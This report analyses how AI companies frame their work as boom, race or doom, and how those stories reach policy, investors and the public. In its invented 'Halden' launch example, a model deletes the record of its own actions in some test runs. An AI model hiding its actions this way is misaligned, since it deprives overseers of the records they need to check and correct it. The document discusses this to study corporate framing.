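# Race, Boom and Doom: How AI Companies Describe Their Work and What It Does to Policy, Investment and Public Opinion

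## The companies, their audiences and the three stories they tell

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) describe their work in three main ways: as a source of wealth, health and scientific discovery; as a race that one company or country will win; and as a danger to humanity. One company may tell all three stories, sometimes in a single document. Few legislators, investors or voters can examine the most advanced systems for themselves, so they rely heavily on what the companies tell them.

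AI companies often use two terms when they talk about their work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. There is no agreed test for either, so speakers can announce that either is near without having to meet a shared standard.

### The companies

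A frontier company is one that builds the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. Former OpenAI leaders formed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021, according to the Associated Press' *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026). Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds the Gemini models, which Google has put into its search engine and maps. Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched an AI agent called Muse in August 2026. Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in 2023. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June.

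Nvidia is on the list because it sells the chips that most of these companies use to train and run their models. It therefore earns money whichever of them leads, but a general slowdown would reduce its sales.

These firms compete, but they also fund and supply one another more than the word "race" suggests. Microsoft supplied the money and computing power behind ChatGPT and then built its own assistant on the same technology. Google and Anthropic have committed $26 billion to SpaceX, a direct rival, for the use of Nvidia chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (2026).

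### What a frame is

The communication scholar Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame an issue is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". The selection favours a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though a text need not include all four. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news. Reporters presented civil wars abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, judged them to be atheist aggressors, and recommended American support for the other side.

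Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that shows how much selection can change people's choices when the facts stay the same. The two asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain; the second gave a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Some 72% chose the certain option. The experimenters then described the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would certainly die; under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% chose the certain option this time.

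That result, like almost everything written about AI talk, is subject to a caution from Entman. Readers bring their own beliefs to a text, so finding a frame in it does not guarantee that the frame influences what they think.

### Boom, race and doom

The boom narrative is the account in which AI brings great wealth, health and scientific progress, so that delay is costly. In the race narrative, AI development is a contest between countries or companies that someone will win. The doom narrative is the account in which AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Set against Entman's four slots, they differ like this:

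| | Boom | Race | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Disease, poverty and stagnation last longer than they need to | A rival may build the most powerful AI first | People may lose control of AI, and with it their lives |
| Cause | Fear and regulation hold builders back | The rival's effort, and hesitation at home | Developers build systems whose goals they cannot reliably set |
| Judgement | Building is good and obstruction does harm | Our side can be trusted with the lead, theirs cannot | Pressing on without a means of control is reckless |
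| Remedy | Build faster, with fewer rules | Money, chips and electricity at home; limits on what the rival can buy | Slow down, stop, or accept strict international control |

The boom and doom stories appear in their purest form outside the companies. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen with a problem statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction. Andreessen argues that "everything good is downstream of growth" and sees stagnation and regulatory overreach as the enemies. The institute expects a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human well-being, to wipe out humanity, and it wants governments to halt or strictly regulate development. The comparison is good evidence of what each position contains, but it covers only one text per camp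 and so reveals little about how many people hold either view.

The race column draws on a larger body of text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019 for descriptions of AI as a competition. It counted talk of an "arms race" or a "Sputnik moment", as well as milder phrases such as "battle for talent". It classified each use as an attempt to explain the state of the world, motivate a change, or criticise the frame itself. Explanation was the most common purpose. In the United States, people who used the frame to motivate change came most often from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The number of articles using the frame rose over the period, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015, before the well-known "arms race" headlines of 2017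 and 2018.

The boom and doom stories conflict, since one is an argument for speed and the other for restraint, but the race story is compatible with either. A speaker can want to win because the technology will bring abundance, or because it is so dangerous that only the right people should have it first. This flexibility probably explains some of the race story's appeal to companies, which can give different audiences different reasons for winning.

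Other writers draw attention to present harms that the three stories leave out. In *AI Risks*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) named doomsayers and warriors, but also "reformers", who care about biased policing, sexist hiring software and badly paid contract workers. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites an analysis that found four narratives in news coverage, one of them about immediate harms to society. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between apocalypse and redemption is itself the problem, because it distracts people from data centres and AI weapons that already exist.

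### Channels and audiences

Companies tell these stories through at least six channels, each with a main audience.

- Essays by chief executives go to the public, and through the press to officials and staff. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down on 12 September 2026, a date given by Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*.
- Charters and statements of purpose speak to recruits and partners, and sometimes bind the company. Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against "the long-term benefit of humanity", as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains.
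- Testimony and private briefings are for officials.
- Replies to government consultations reach the civil servants who draft rules. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study of 302 replies to the draft of the European Union's AI Act, in which different groups framed their concerns in distinct and often conflicting ways.
- Advertising and product events are for customers, and the public sees them too.
- Investor documents are for people deciding whether to buy shares. American securities law governs their contents.

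Speakers adapt to their audiences. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met leaders of two House committees in the same week as Nvidia's large conference in Washington. *'The Show Must Go On' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Huang wore a suit and tie to Congress instead of his usual leather jacket.

Two companies used investor documents very differently in 2026. SpaceX wrote of an "age of abundance" in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares. It put its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion and attributed 93% of that to AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). The Oman Observer pointed out that a total addressable market is the revenue a company could earn if it captured an entire market, not a forecast.

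In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned its investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The filing's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Both reporters called the warnings the wildest of their kind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, however, judged the filing by what Anthropic says elsewhere and found that the company had played the danger down "quite a lot" and wanted to sound as normal as possible (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). His reading is compatible with theirs, because the reporters were comparing Anthropic with other companies.

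The race story also appears in the same filing. Anthropic told investors that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better ones. It also promised to work with free societies against AI-powered surveillance states.

A warning in a prospectus carries a different weight from one in an essay. Before the filing appeared, the site The State of AI remarked that Anthropic had been able to discuss extinction with little consequence, but that its officers and directors would now have to sign their names to what it said. False statements in a prospectus do carry legal risk. But companies also get sued over dangers they failed to disclose, so their lawyers have reason to list everything, and the length of the list is weak evidence of what the company believes. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing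 spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic wrote little there about the risks to everyone else.

Messages meant for one audience also reach others. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October 2026, lawmakers and White House officials had come to see the leaders of AI companies as a political liability.

### One launch, told three times

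In this invented example, a company called Halden releases a new model. Programming jobs that took the previous model a day take this one an hour, and it costs half as much to run. During testing, it found 40 previously unknown flaws in widely used software. In three of 500 test runs, it deleted the record of its own actions. The best Chinese model is about seven months behind.

In a senator's office, Halden's head of policy talks about the seven months and the forty flaws, and warns that an adversary with this model could attack American hospitals and power stations. The head of policy says that America has the model first, and will keep its lead only if Halden gets permission to build a data centre quickly.

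The finance chief, speaking to a pension fund, starts with the hour and the halved cost, then argues that every company that employs programmers is a possible customer and that a year's delay would lose those customers to a competitor. The company discloses the deleted records on page 80 of the prospectus.

Halden's head of safety describes the three test runs in detail to a young researcher who has offers from two other laboratories. Nobody fully understands why they happened. The head of safety says that somebody is going to build systems like this, and that it had better be people who look for such things before release.

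Nobody in this example lies. Each listener hears a selection of the same facts and, based on that selection, a request for a permit, an investment or a signed contract. The senator never learns about the deleted records. Real companies match stories to audiences less strictly. Schneier and Sanders observed in 2023 that the heads of OpenAI and Meta were using talk of danger to ask officials for rules that they said would protect people from criminals and terrorists.

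### Three questions to ask of any statement

Suppose an executive tells a Senate committee that China is racing to build AGI. Researchers can investigate whether that is true by looking at Chinese budgets, laboratories and plans. To assess whether the executive believes it, they can look at what the same person said before there was money in saying it. They can also ask whether the statement changes how senators vote or leads officials in Beijing to respond.

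The answer to one question doesn't settle the others. An executive can sincerely believe something false. A false claim that the US and China are in a race can also become true if the US government acts on it and the Chinese government responds in the same way.

Much of the argument about AI companies mistakenly uses evidence on one question to answer another. Critics have suggested that the companies warn of extinction to advertise their products' power, to distract from present harms, or to win rules that shut out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that they are sincere, but it doesn't establish whether AI is as dangerous as they fear, or whether their warnings help their businesses regardless of motive.

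Claims about the effects of these stories need the most care. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that stories about AI shape what societies can decide about it and so have material consequences. This is plausible, but Rehak bases it on an analysis of the stories, and showing an effect requires evidence about the audience, such as how people voted, where they invested, or whether their opinions changed.

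### Chronology

- July 2017: China's government publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- August 2017: *Wired* runs a headline about a "new global arms race" in AI.
- October 2022: The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a one-sentence warning about extinction.
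- October 2023: Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto".
- July 2025: The White House publishes an AI plan under the title "Winning the Race".
- February 2026: President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- June 2026: SpaceX, by now the owner of xAI, sells shares to the public.
- September 2026: An Anthropic researcher resigns with a public warning, and Amodei calls for a slowdown.
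- October and November 2026: Anthropic publishes its prospectus and goes public.
- December 2026: Huang appears before House committee leaders.

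## The case that AI brings abundance and should be built quickly

The boom narrative rests largely on six texts by four men. Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023 and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" four months later. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote "The Intelligence Age" in 2024 and *The Gentle Singularity* in 2025. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the most detailed of the six, and Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, added a letter called "Personal Superintelligence" in July 2025. They disagree about who should control AI and how far governments should regulate it, but they share most of one argument:

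1. A shortage of intelligence holds back science, medicine and economic growth.
2. AI will make intelligence cheap and plentiful.
3. Cures and wealth will therefore arrive years or decades sooner than they otherwise would.
4. Each year of delay costs the lives and wealth that an earlier start would have saved.

Altman sounded even more confident in 2026. In July he said that for the first time in more than a decade he had thought about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence (Fortune, 2026).

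### How cheap intelligence would speed up progress

Altman writes that intelligence and energy "have been the fundamental limiters on human progress for a long time". He expects both to become abundant in the 2030s through self-reinforcing processes. AI helps researchers build better AI, and its revenue pays for more data centres. Eventually, he expects, robots will mine the minerals, run the factories and build more robots. Once machines build the data centres too, he reasons, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity. He put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which would cost about a two-hundredth of a cent at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, though an AI agent that works for hours uses far more.

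Growth theory offers some support for this case. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a report on whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. Over the past 10,000 years growth sped up, because more output supported more people, who in turn produced more output and more ideas. This process ended in the late 19th century, when birth rates stopped rising with wealth, and income per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate since. If AI can do people's work, a richer economy can again add workers by building data centres. This explains how growth that fast could happen, but only if AI replaces nearly all human labour, and the theory cannot predict whether it will.

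Amodei is more careful about what intelligence can do alone. He argues that when intelligence is plentiful, other things limit progress, just as a shortage of planes limits an air force with plenty of pilots. He names five limits: the speed of the physical world, missing data, the unpredictability of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Because experiments take time and often build on one another, he doubts that AI could fit a century of progress in biology into one year, but he thinks it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

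That estimate starts from a guess that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. Amodei thinks that many more talented researchers could raise the rate at least tenfold, and he expects AI to supply them as "virtual biologists" who design experiments and direct laboratory robots. He points out that the same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Scientists also knew from the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. These cases show that a lack of insight sometimes delayed progress, but not how often, because they are all successes and exclude good ideas that people had early and could not test.

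Amodei therefore forecasts that, with AI, medicine will prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and extend the human lifespan to 150 years. He calls the list guesswork. The lifespan forecast is the weakest. Amodei considers another doubling "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century, but that gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children. He acknowledges that slowing ageing is a different problem.

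### What a year's delay would cost

Suppose a disease kills a million people a year, and AI would bring the cure in 2036 instead of 2060. Fast development would then save 24 million lives, and each year of delay would mean a million more deaths. Andreessen states the moral conclusion most bluntly, writing in the manifesto that slowing AI will lead to deaths and that deaths AI would have prevented, had it not been blocked, are a form of murder.

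People who fear AI can put their own figures into the same calculation. Suppose a year's delay leads to ten million deaths that AI would have prevented, but gives researchers time to make AI safer. Eight billion people are alive today, so the delay would, on average, save more lives than it loses if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than one in 800. The case for speed therefore also depends on the danger being tiny or on delay doing almost nothing to reduce it.

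In "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen dismisses the fear that AI will decide to kill people as a category error, since software is not alive and wants nothing. This argument is easier to defend for modest AI than for the systems that chief executives such as Altman and Amodei promise. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of experts who expect AI to speed up science and growth but not to upend military power or risk extinction. Altman and Amodei expect much more powerful systems than these experts do, and neither dismisses the danger. Altman wants developers to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people really want, before they make superintelligence widely available. Amodei calls the risks "the only thing standing between us" and a very good future. Both men accept the benefits Andreessen describes,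 but they do not accept that every delay is a harm.

### Who gains, and how much regulation the authors accept

Andreessen trusts markets to share the wealth. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates, and everyone else gets the rest. Zuckerberg wants each person to have their own superintelligence to pursue their aims. He says rivals would instead automate all valuable work centrally and leave people to live on handouts.

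Altman warned in "The Intelligence Age" that without enough chips and energy, AI would become "mostly a tool for rich people". The technology writer M.G. Siegler considered this passage the real substance of the essay. The remedy is more data centres, which OpenAI also needs for its business. In 2025 Altman added that superintelligence should not be too concentrated in any person, company or country. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and the new wealth to make new social policies possible, but he does not name the policies.

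Amodei doubts that the gains will spread by themselves. Annual income per head is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and he writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched only the developed world. His "dream scenario", which the website AI for Less Suffering quotes, is growth of 20% a year in developing countries. With a stable population, ten years of that growth would raise income per head from $2,000 to about $12,400, a sixth of the present American figure. He is less confident of this than of the medical forecasts, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to fix with intelligence than a problem in biology might be.

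Of the four, Andreessen accepts the least regulation. He wants companies to build as fast as they can and opposes rules that would protect large firms from start-ups. Zuckerberg promises to be careful about safety and about which models Meta releases openly, which leaves those decisions with Meta. Altman would give users wide freedom within "broad bounds society has to decide on". Amodei accepts the most regulation. He would first require companies to disclose their safety practices, then add binding rules as evidence accumulates, since rules written too early may become "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* called this approach "dangerously naive" for someone who believed powerful AI was one or two years away.

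### How the essays persuade

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares "The Intelligence Age" and "Machines of Loving Grace" using critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how wording and omission build a speaker's authority. It finds that both essays disclaim hype before making enormous predictions, present AGI as the next step in history, mention risks without changing their conclusions, and make their authors' companies seem indispensable while leaving out the companies' commercial interests.

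One of Barkett's examples is Altman's phrase "deep learning worked", which presents years of disputed research choices and huge investments as a plain fact that nobody decided on. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets but himself forecasts the end of most disease. Barkett also argues that presenting the suffering of the world's poorest as a consequence of not proceeding shifts the burden of proof onto critics, which is how the argument against delay works in debate.

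Barkett goes too far in treating Amodei's caveats as empty. The proposed test is whether a caveat narrows the claims that follow it, and some of Amodei's do. Because he thinks there are limits to what intelligence can achieve, he rejects the idea of a century of progress in one year, and he sees "no strong reason" to think AI will favour democracy. Barkett reads his phrase "eternal 1991" as a forecast of democracy's permanent triumph, but Amodei wrote only that a successful coalition of democracies "could optimistically" lead there. Two essays are also limited evidence for the larger claim that a company's position pushes its leader towards this kind of writing. Barkett did not study how readers responded.

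In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) use the philosophy of language to examine individual words that have a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one. A speaker can let an audience hear the richer meaning and retreat to the narrow one when challenged, which they call "glosslighting". For instance, Google describes AI agents as software that shows "reasoning, planning, and memory" and has some autonomy. LaCroix and colleagues reply that, in technical terms, an agent is a program that generates text, uses other software, stores the results and repeats until it reaches a stopping point.

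The three count such language as strategic even if the speaker does not intend to deceive, because its effects are foreseeable and companies benefit from them. This definition makes the charge hard to disprove, and they did not measure what audiences understood. They also argue that "agentic" AI is new mostly in name. That claim was weak by late 2026, when these programs often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

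### How the dated forecasts have fared

Vague wording makes forecasts hard to check. Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term" in 2025, according to Lockwood, who collects AI leaders' predictions. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz called Altman's forecasts for 2025 to 2027 bold, but noted that much depended on the word "may". Some of these forecasts can still be compared with events.

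| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2025: agents do "real cognitive work" and change programming for good | 2025 | Correct, though Altman was describing a change already under way |
| Altman, 2025: AI systems "figure out novel insights" | 2026, "likely" | Correct in mathematics |
| Amodei, 2024: "powerful AI" arrives | As early as 2026, perhaps much later | Partly met |
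| Altman, 2025: robots do tasks in the real world | 2027, "may" | Not yet due, and too vague to fail |
| Altman, 2024: superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | About 2030 to 2032, if "a few" means two or three | Not yet due |
| Amodei, 2024: a century of medical progress | Five to ten years after powerful AI | Not yet due |

VentureBeat noted that a thousand days is about 2.7 years. By early December 2026, only about 800 days had passed since Altman's essay, and he had added that superintelligence "may take longer".

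Amodei's forecast is the most useful to check because he defined "powerful AI". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. It would prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software and extremely good novels from scratch. By December 2026, AI had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics and was writing most of the leading laboratories' code. People who dismissed such predictions as hype in 2024 were wrong about mathematics and software.

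The condition "most relevant fields" is harder to meet. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended work. In their project's first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. A computer can check a proof, and tests can catch many faults in a program, but much of medicine and economic policy offers no such quick check. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence for Amodei's forecasts in those fields.

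### From capability to benefit

A more capable model does not by itself make anyone healthier or richer. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and regard AI as transformative, but they argue that how quickly it has effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Their examples of benefits that people have resisted include self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and AI legal advice, which some rules forbid.

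The two sides disagree most directly about medicine. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that "maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI". The Center for Humane Technology played the clip on its podcast before a guest disputed such promises. Even if AI finds drugs much faster, they must still go through human trials. Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he expects AI to produce more drugs with effects as clear as theirs.

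Kapoor and colleagues place Amodei's compressed century among views that often ignore obstacles such as clinical trials. This is unfair to Amodei, who discusses trials at length, though he bets that better drugs will shorten them. Kapoor and colleagues want research into changing the testing itself, including how far computer simulation could replace some of it. Andreessen could accept much of that as an argument for fewer rules. If trials and adoption limit how quickly cures reach patients, releasing a model a year earlier would bring a cure forward by less than a year, and shortening the trials may save more lives.

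## The case that the United States must beat China

The race narrative gives a reason to hurry that does not depend on cures or wealth. The argument is that AI may soon give one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly. No authoritarian state should have that power, and China is the authoritarian state closest to it, so the United States must stay ahead. Company leaders were using China as an argument years before anyone put it in these terms, at first for more ordinary purposes.

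### Where the story came from

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles reacted quickly. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

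Altman began telling American intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. The New Yorker later reported these conversations, and Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* retells them. When officials pressed Altman for a source, he named none and answered, "I've heard things." One official looked into the claim and concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". That conclusion doesn't establish that Altman made the project up, as Futurism infers, since he could have believed the rumour and still used it to seek funding.

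Zuckerberg instead cited Chinese competition as a reason not to regulate American technology companies strictly or break up Facebook. In April 2018 he testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that strict rules on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. A photographer captured his notes, which the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, quotes. They included the reply "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case a senator suggested splitting up Facebook. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's second-in-command, said people realised that China's big firms were "not going to be broken up". The institute points out that the Chinese government soon toughened its competition enforcement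 against two of the largest, Alibaba and Tencent.

The argument gained official standing in 2021 through the National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In its final report, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls, government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI technology abroad. After the commission closed that October, Schmidt and its director continued its work at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a privately funded body.

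Up to this point the fear was mostly of falling behind, which a country can recover from. After ChatGPT was released in 2022, according to Transformer, a stronger view spread among Biden administration officials: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate for good. If the loser can never catch up, the race can justify far greater sacrifices and risks than ordinary competition.

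American officials have misjudged a rival's strength before. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications that use the phrase "AI cold war". Critics in this literature recall the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the first Cold War, when Washington based policy on Soviet leads that did not exist. The parallel is a reason to check the claims about China, as a later section does, but it does not prove them wrong.

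### The military argument and the entente

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for lasting dominance in a long essay called "Situational Awareness". One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, takes the Gulf War of 1991 as its model. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

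Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to open a similar gap within a few years. Billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks the leader could destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before anyone fired them. Better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

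In 2024 he thought Chinese models were no better than those of second-tier American laboratories, but that China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in the previous decade as the entire United States has, and he believed security at American laboratories was so weak that spies could steal a finished model.

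Aschenbrenner's main argument against authoritarian control is that it could become permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Robots would obey, so a ruler with superintelligence could end the risk of coups and revolts. Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are. A permanent dictatorship would prevent a society from correcting its mistakes by arguing and changing its leaders.

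In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed a plan for using the lead. He called it an "entente strategy" and credited the idea to a draft from RAND, an American research organisation. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share in AI's benefits to countries that supported it (the "carrot"). As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition than facing "a superior foe".

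Aschenbrenner would offer China a bargain once it is clear that America will win, including a promise that nobody will interfere in its affairs. But according to The Decoder, Amodei urged democratic governments in January 2026 to have their spy agencies "disrupt and degrade" autocracies from within. Chinese leaders who read that have little reason to believe they would stay in power if they accepted the bargain.

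Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, a company that supplies data and software for AI, made the case in a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration. It read, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." The advertisement pointed readers to a five-point plan for more federal investment in AI and different spending priorities, according to *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025). The accompanying letter is less warlike in places. In it, Wang asked the White House to have agencies look for gaps in existing AI rules, called for the government's standards institute to develop ways of testing AI systems, and offered Scale AI as a partner.

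By then the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had gone further than Wang and recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 study of how such a programme might work, says that the idea had circulated in Silicon Valley for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought it into the mainstream. Altman had told officials in 2017, seven years before the commission's recommendation, that China was running such a project.

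### Two meanings of winning

People who agree that America must win disagree about what winning means. Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 100,000 of its best chips to a Chinese cloud company. If winning means building AGI first, the sale hurts America because the buyer can train better models with the chips. If it means that the world runs on American technology, the sale helps, because Chinese engineers will write their software for Nvidia's chips and the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will lose a customer.

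Anthropic holds the first view. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei called export controls the most important policy in any field for American national security. He reasoned that more chips always produce a better model, however efficient the methods become. In his view, cheaper training makes the controls more important, because a rival with a billion dollars' worth of chips could build something much more powerful.

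Anthropic set out the policy in detail in May 2026. Its *2028* (2026) estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and argues that the United States could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". To do so, it would have to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and prevent distillation, in which a laboratory trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that found Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

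David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, holds the second view. He said winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is everything from chips to finished applications. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sacks defends selling to China itself by arguing that a country cut off from American chips will learn to make its own.

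Part of the disagreement is about when AGI will arrive. If it is two years away, it hardly matters whose chips Chinese companies prefer in 2040. If AI changes the world slowly, as electricity did, market share may matter more than a brief lead in the best models. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". His claim was premature, given how far AI had advanced in mathematics and programming by late 2026.

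The rest of the disagreement is about how China would respond, and each side has a point. Amodei conceded at the CFR event that export controls may have stimulated China's chip industry. He put Huawei about four years behind Nvidia and guessed that closing the gap would take ten or twenty years, by which time the critical period would be over. Anthropic adds that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. This weakens Sacks's argument, because a government that wanted its own chips while it could still buy American ones will probably still want them if sales resume.

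The two policies have more in common than their slogans. Anthropic also wants the US government to promote exports of American AI, and Scale AI told the White House that countries may soon have to choose between Western and Chinese technology. Almost everyone in this debate would sell chips to Brazil or Indonesia, perhaps with conditions to keep them from reaching China. They disagree mainly about selling to China itself.

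### Whose interests each version fits

Nvidia loses customers because of export controls, but Anthropic, which buys chips and sells access to models, loses few sales. The controls also hold back Chinese laboratories that offer cheaper models, and may leave more chips for American buyers. Action against distillation would also protect Anthropic's main product. Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, stood to gain from more federal spending on AI, and Facebook wanted to avoid a break-up. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) calls the story of an existential battle with China "a convenient shield" against attempts to limit the industry's power.

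The argument could still be correct even if all of this is true. Anthropic and Nvidia make opposite claims about chips, and both profit from what they say. If profiting from a claim were enough to refute it, the cases for and against selling chips to China would both fail, and officials would still have to decide whether to grant export licences. People can also believe a claim before they stand to gain from it. Some of the studies that He and Heeks reviewed conclude that talk of an AI cold war rests partly on genuine conviction.

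A company's interest in an argument explains why it pays to repeat it and leaves out the facts that count against it, so other people have to supply those facts. The official who heard Altman's story in 2017 handled it well by looking into whether the Chinese project existed, rather than considering only the request for money.

### Would a lead of months be decisive?

The Gulf War comparison depends on how much AI speeds up military research. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years equals the 20 to 30 years that the coalition had over Iraq, but a lead of six months equals only five years. Aschenbrenner says that "mere months" could be decisive if AI improves itself so quickly that a few months separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. Even then, armies would still need factories to turn designs into weapons, and some of the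 limits that Amodei sees on medical progress, such as the speed of the physical world, also apply to missiles.

Amodei has made a more extreme comparison, reported in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, likening a nation with AI fighting one without it to marines fighting medieval swordsmen. But China has AI, and by Anthropic's own estimate Chinese models are only some months behind. We can't learn much about a gap that size from the comparison.

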